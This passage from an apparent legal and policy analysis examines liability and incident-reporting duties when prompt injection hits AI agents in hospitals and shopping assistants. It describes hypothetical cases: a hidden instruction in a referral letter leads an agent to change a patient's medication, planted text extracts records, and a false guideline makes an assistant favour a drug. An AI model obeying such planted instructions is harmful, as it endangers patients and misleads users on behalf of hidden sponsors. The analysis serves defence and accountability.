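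None of the 16 items covers who pays the vendor. A hospital could complete the list and still install a system whose owner had sold a place in its recommendations. A contract could partly address this by requiring the vendor to disclose its sponsors, keep every version of the system prompt and let an auditor read the prompts.

### Who is liable, and who has to report?

Suppose a hidden instruction in a referral letter causes the imaginary hospital's agent to change a patient's medication, and the change harms the patient. In the United States, the patient would normally sue the doctor or the hospital for negligence. The hospital's defence would be weak if it had let the agent change prescriptions without approval, and stronger if a clinician had reviewed the change with the record at hand. Bettelheim warns that providers could face major lawsuits when an agent contributes to a bad outcome.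 There is no settled standard for what a careful hospital should do about prompt injection, so early cases may depend on expert witnesses and documents like the checklist.

The hospital could try to recover the money from the vendor, but the contract may limit what the vendor owes. European patients will soon have a more direct claim under a new product liability directive, which covers software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts can consider security when deciding whether a product was defective, and a manufacturer can't reduce its liability to the patient by blaming a third party who exploited the defect. The patient still has to show that the product was defective, and a vendor will argue that no language model resists every injection.

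Reporting duties depend on the damage rather than the attack. If the agent had sent patient records to a stranger, HIPAA would require the hospital to notify the patients within 60 days and also to tell the government. If tampering makes a medical device seriously injure someone, the manufacturer must report the injury to the FDA within 30 days of learning of it. The European limit for serious incidents is generally 15 days, but it is 10 days after a death or an unexpected serious decline in a person's health, which would probably include an injury from tampering. Neither system requires a report if a planted text makes an unregulated assistant favour one drug and nobody is visibly hurt, which is the outcome a seller would aim for.

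The AI Act will also require reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, though this duty can have little effect until the rules defining those systems apply. Orrick explains that companies that build an AI system on their own general-purpose model, as the makers of the large chatbots do, will report to the EU's AI Office instead of national authorities. An office that receives reports from many hospitals' suppliers could notice the same planted text in several places, which no single hospital could do.

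Section 524B, HIPAA's security rule and Article 15 regulate the target of an attack, so different laws apply to the person who planted the text. A thief whose hidden instruction extracts records or deletes files probably commits a computer crime. Judges in Connecticut and Brazil could punish people who hid text in court filings because the judges already had power over the parties. A drug seller may break advertising law by posting a false guideline online that a hospital's assistant later finds, but a prosecutor would have to prove that the seller intended the assistant to use it and that it changed a decision.

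A seller who only leaves a drawback off his product page faces even less legal risk. Consumer law can treat omitting an important fact as deception, but the AI assistant made the comparison, and the shopper may never have visited the page. The seller and the assistant's owner can blame each other.
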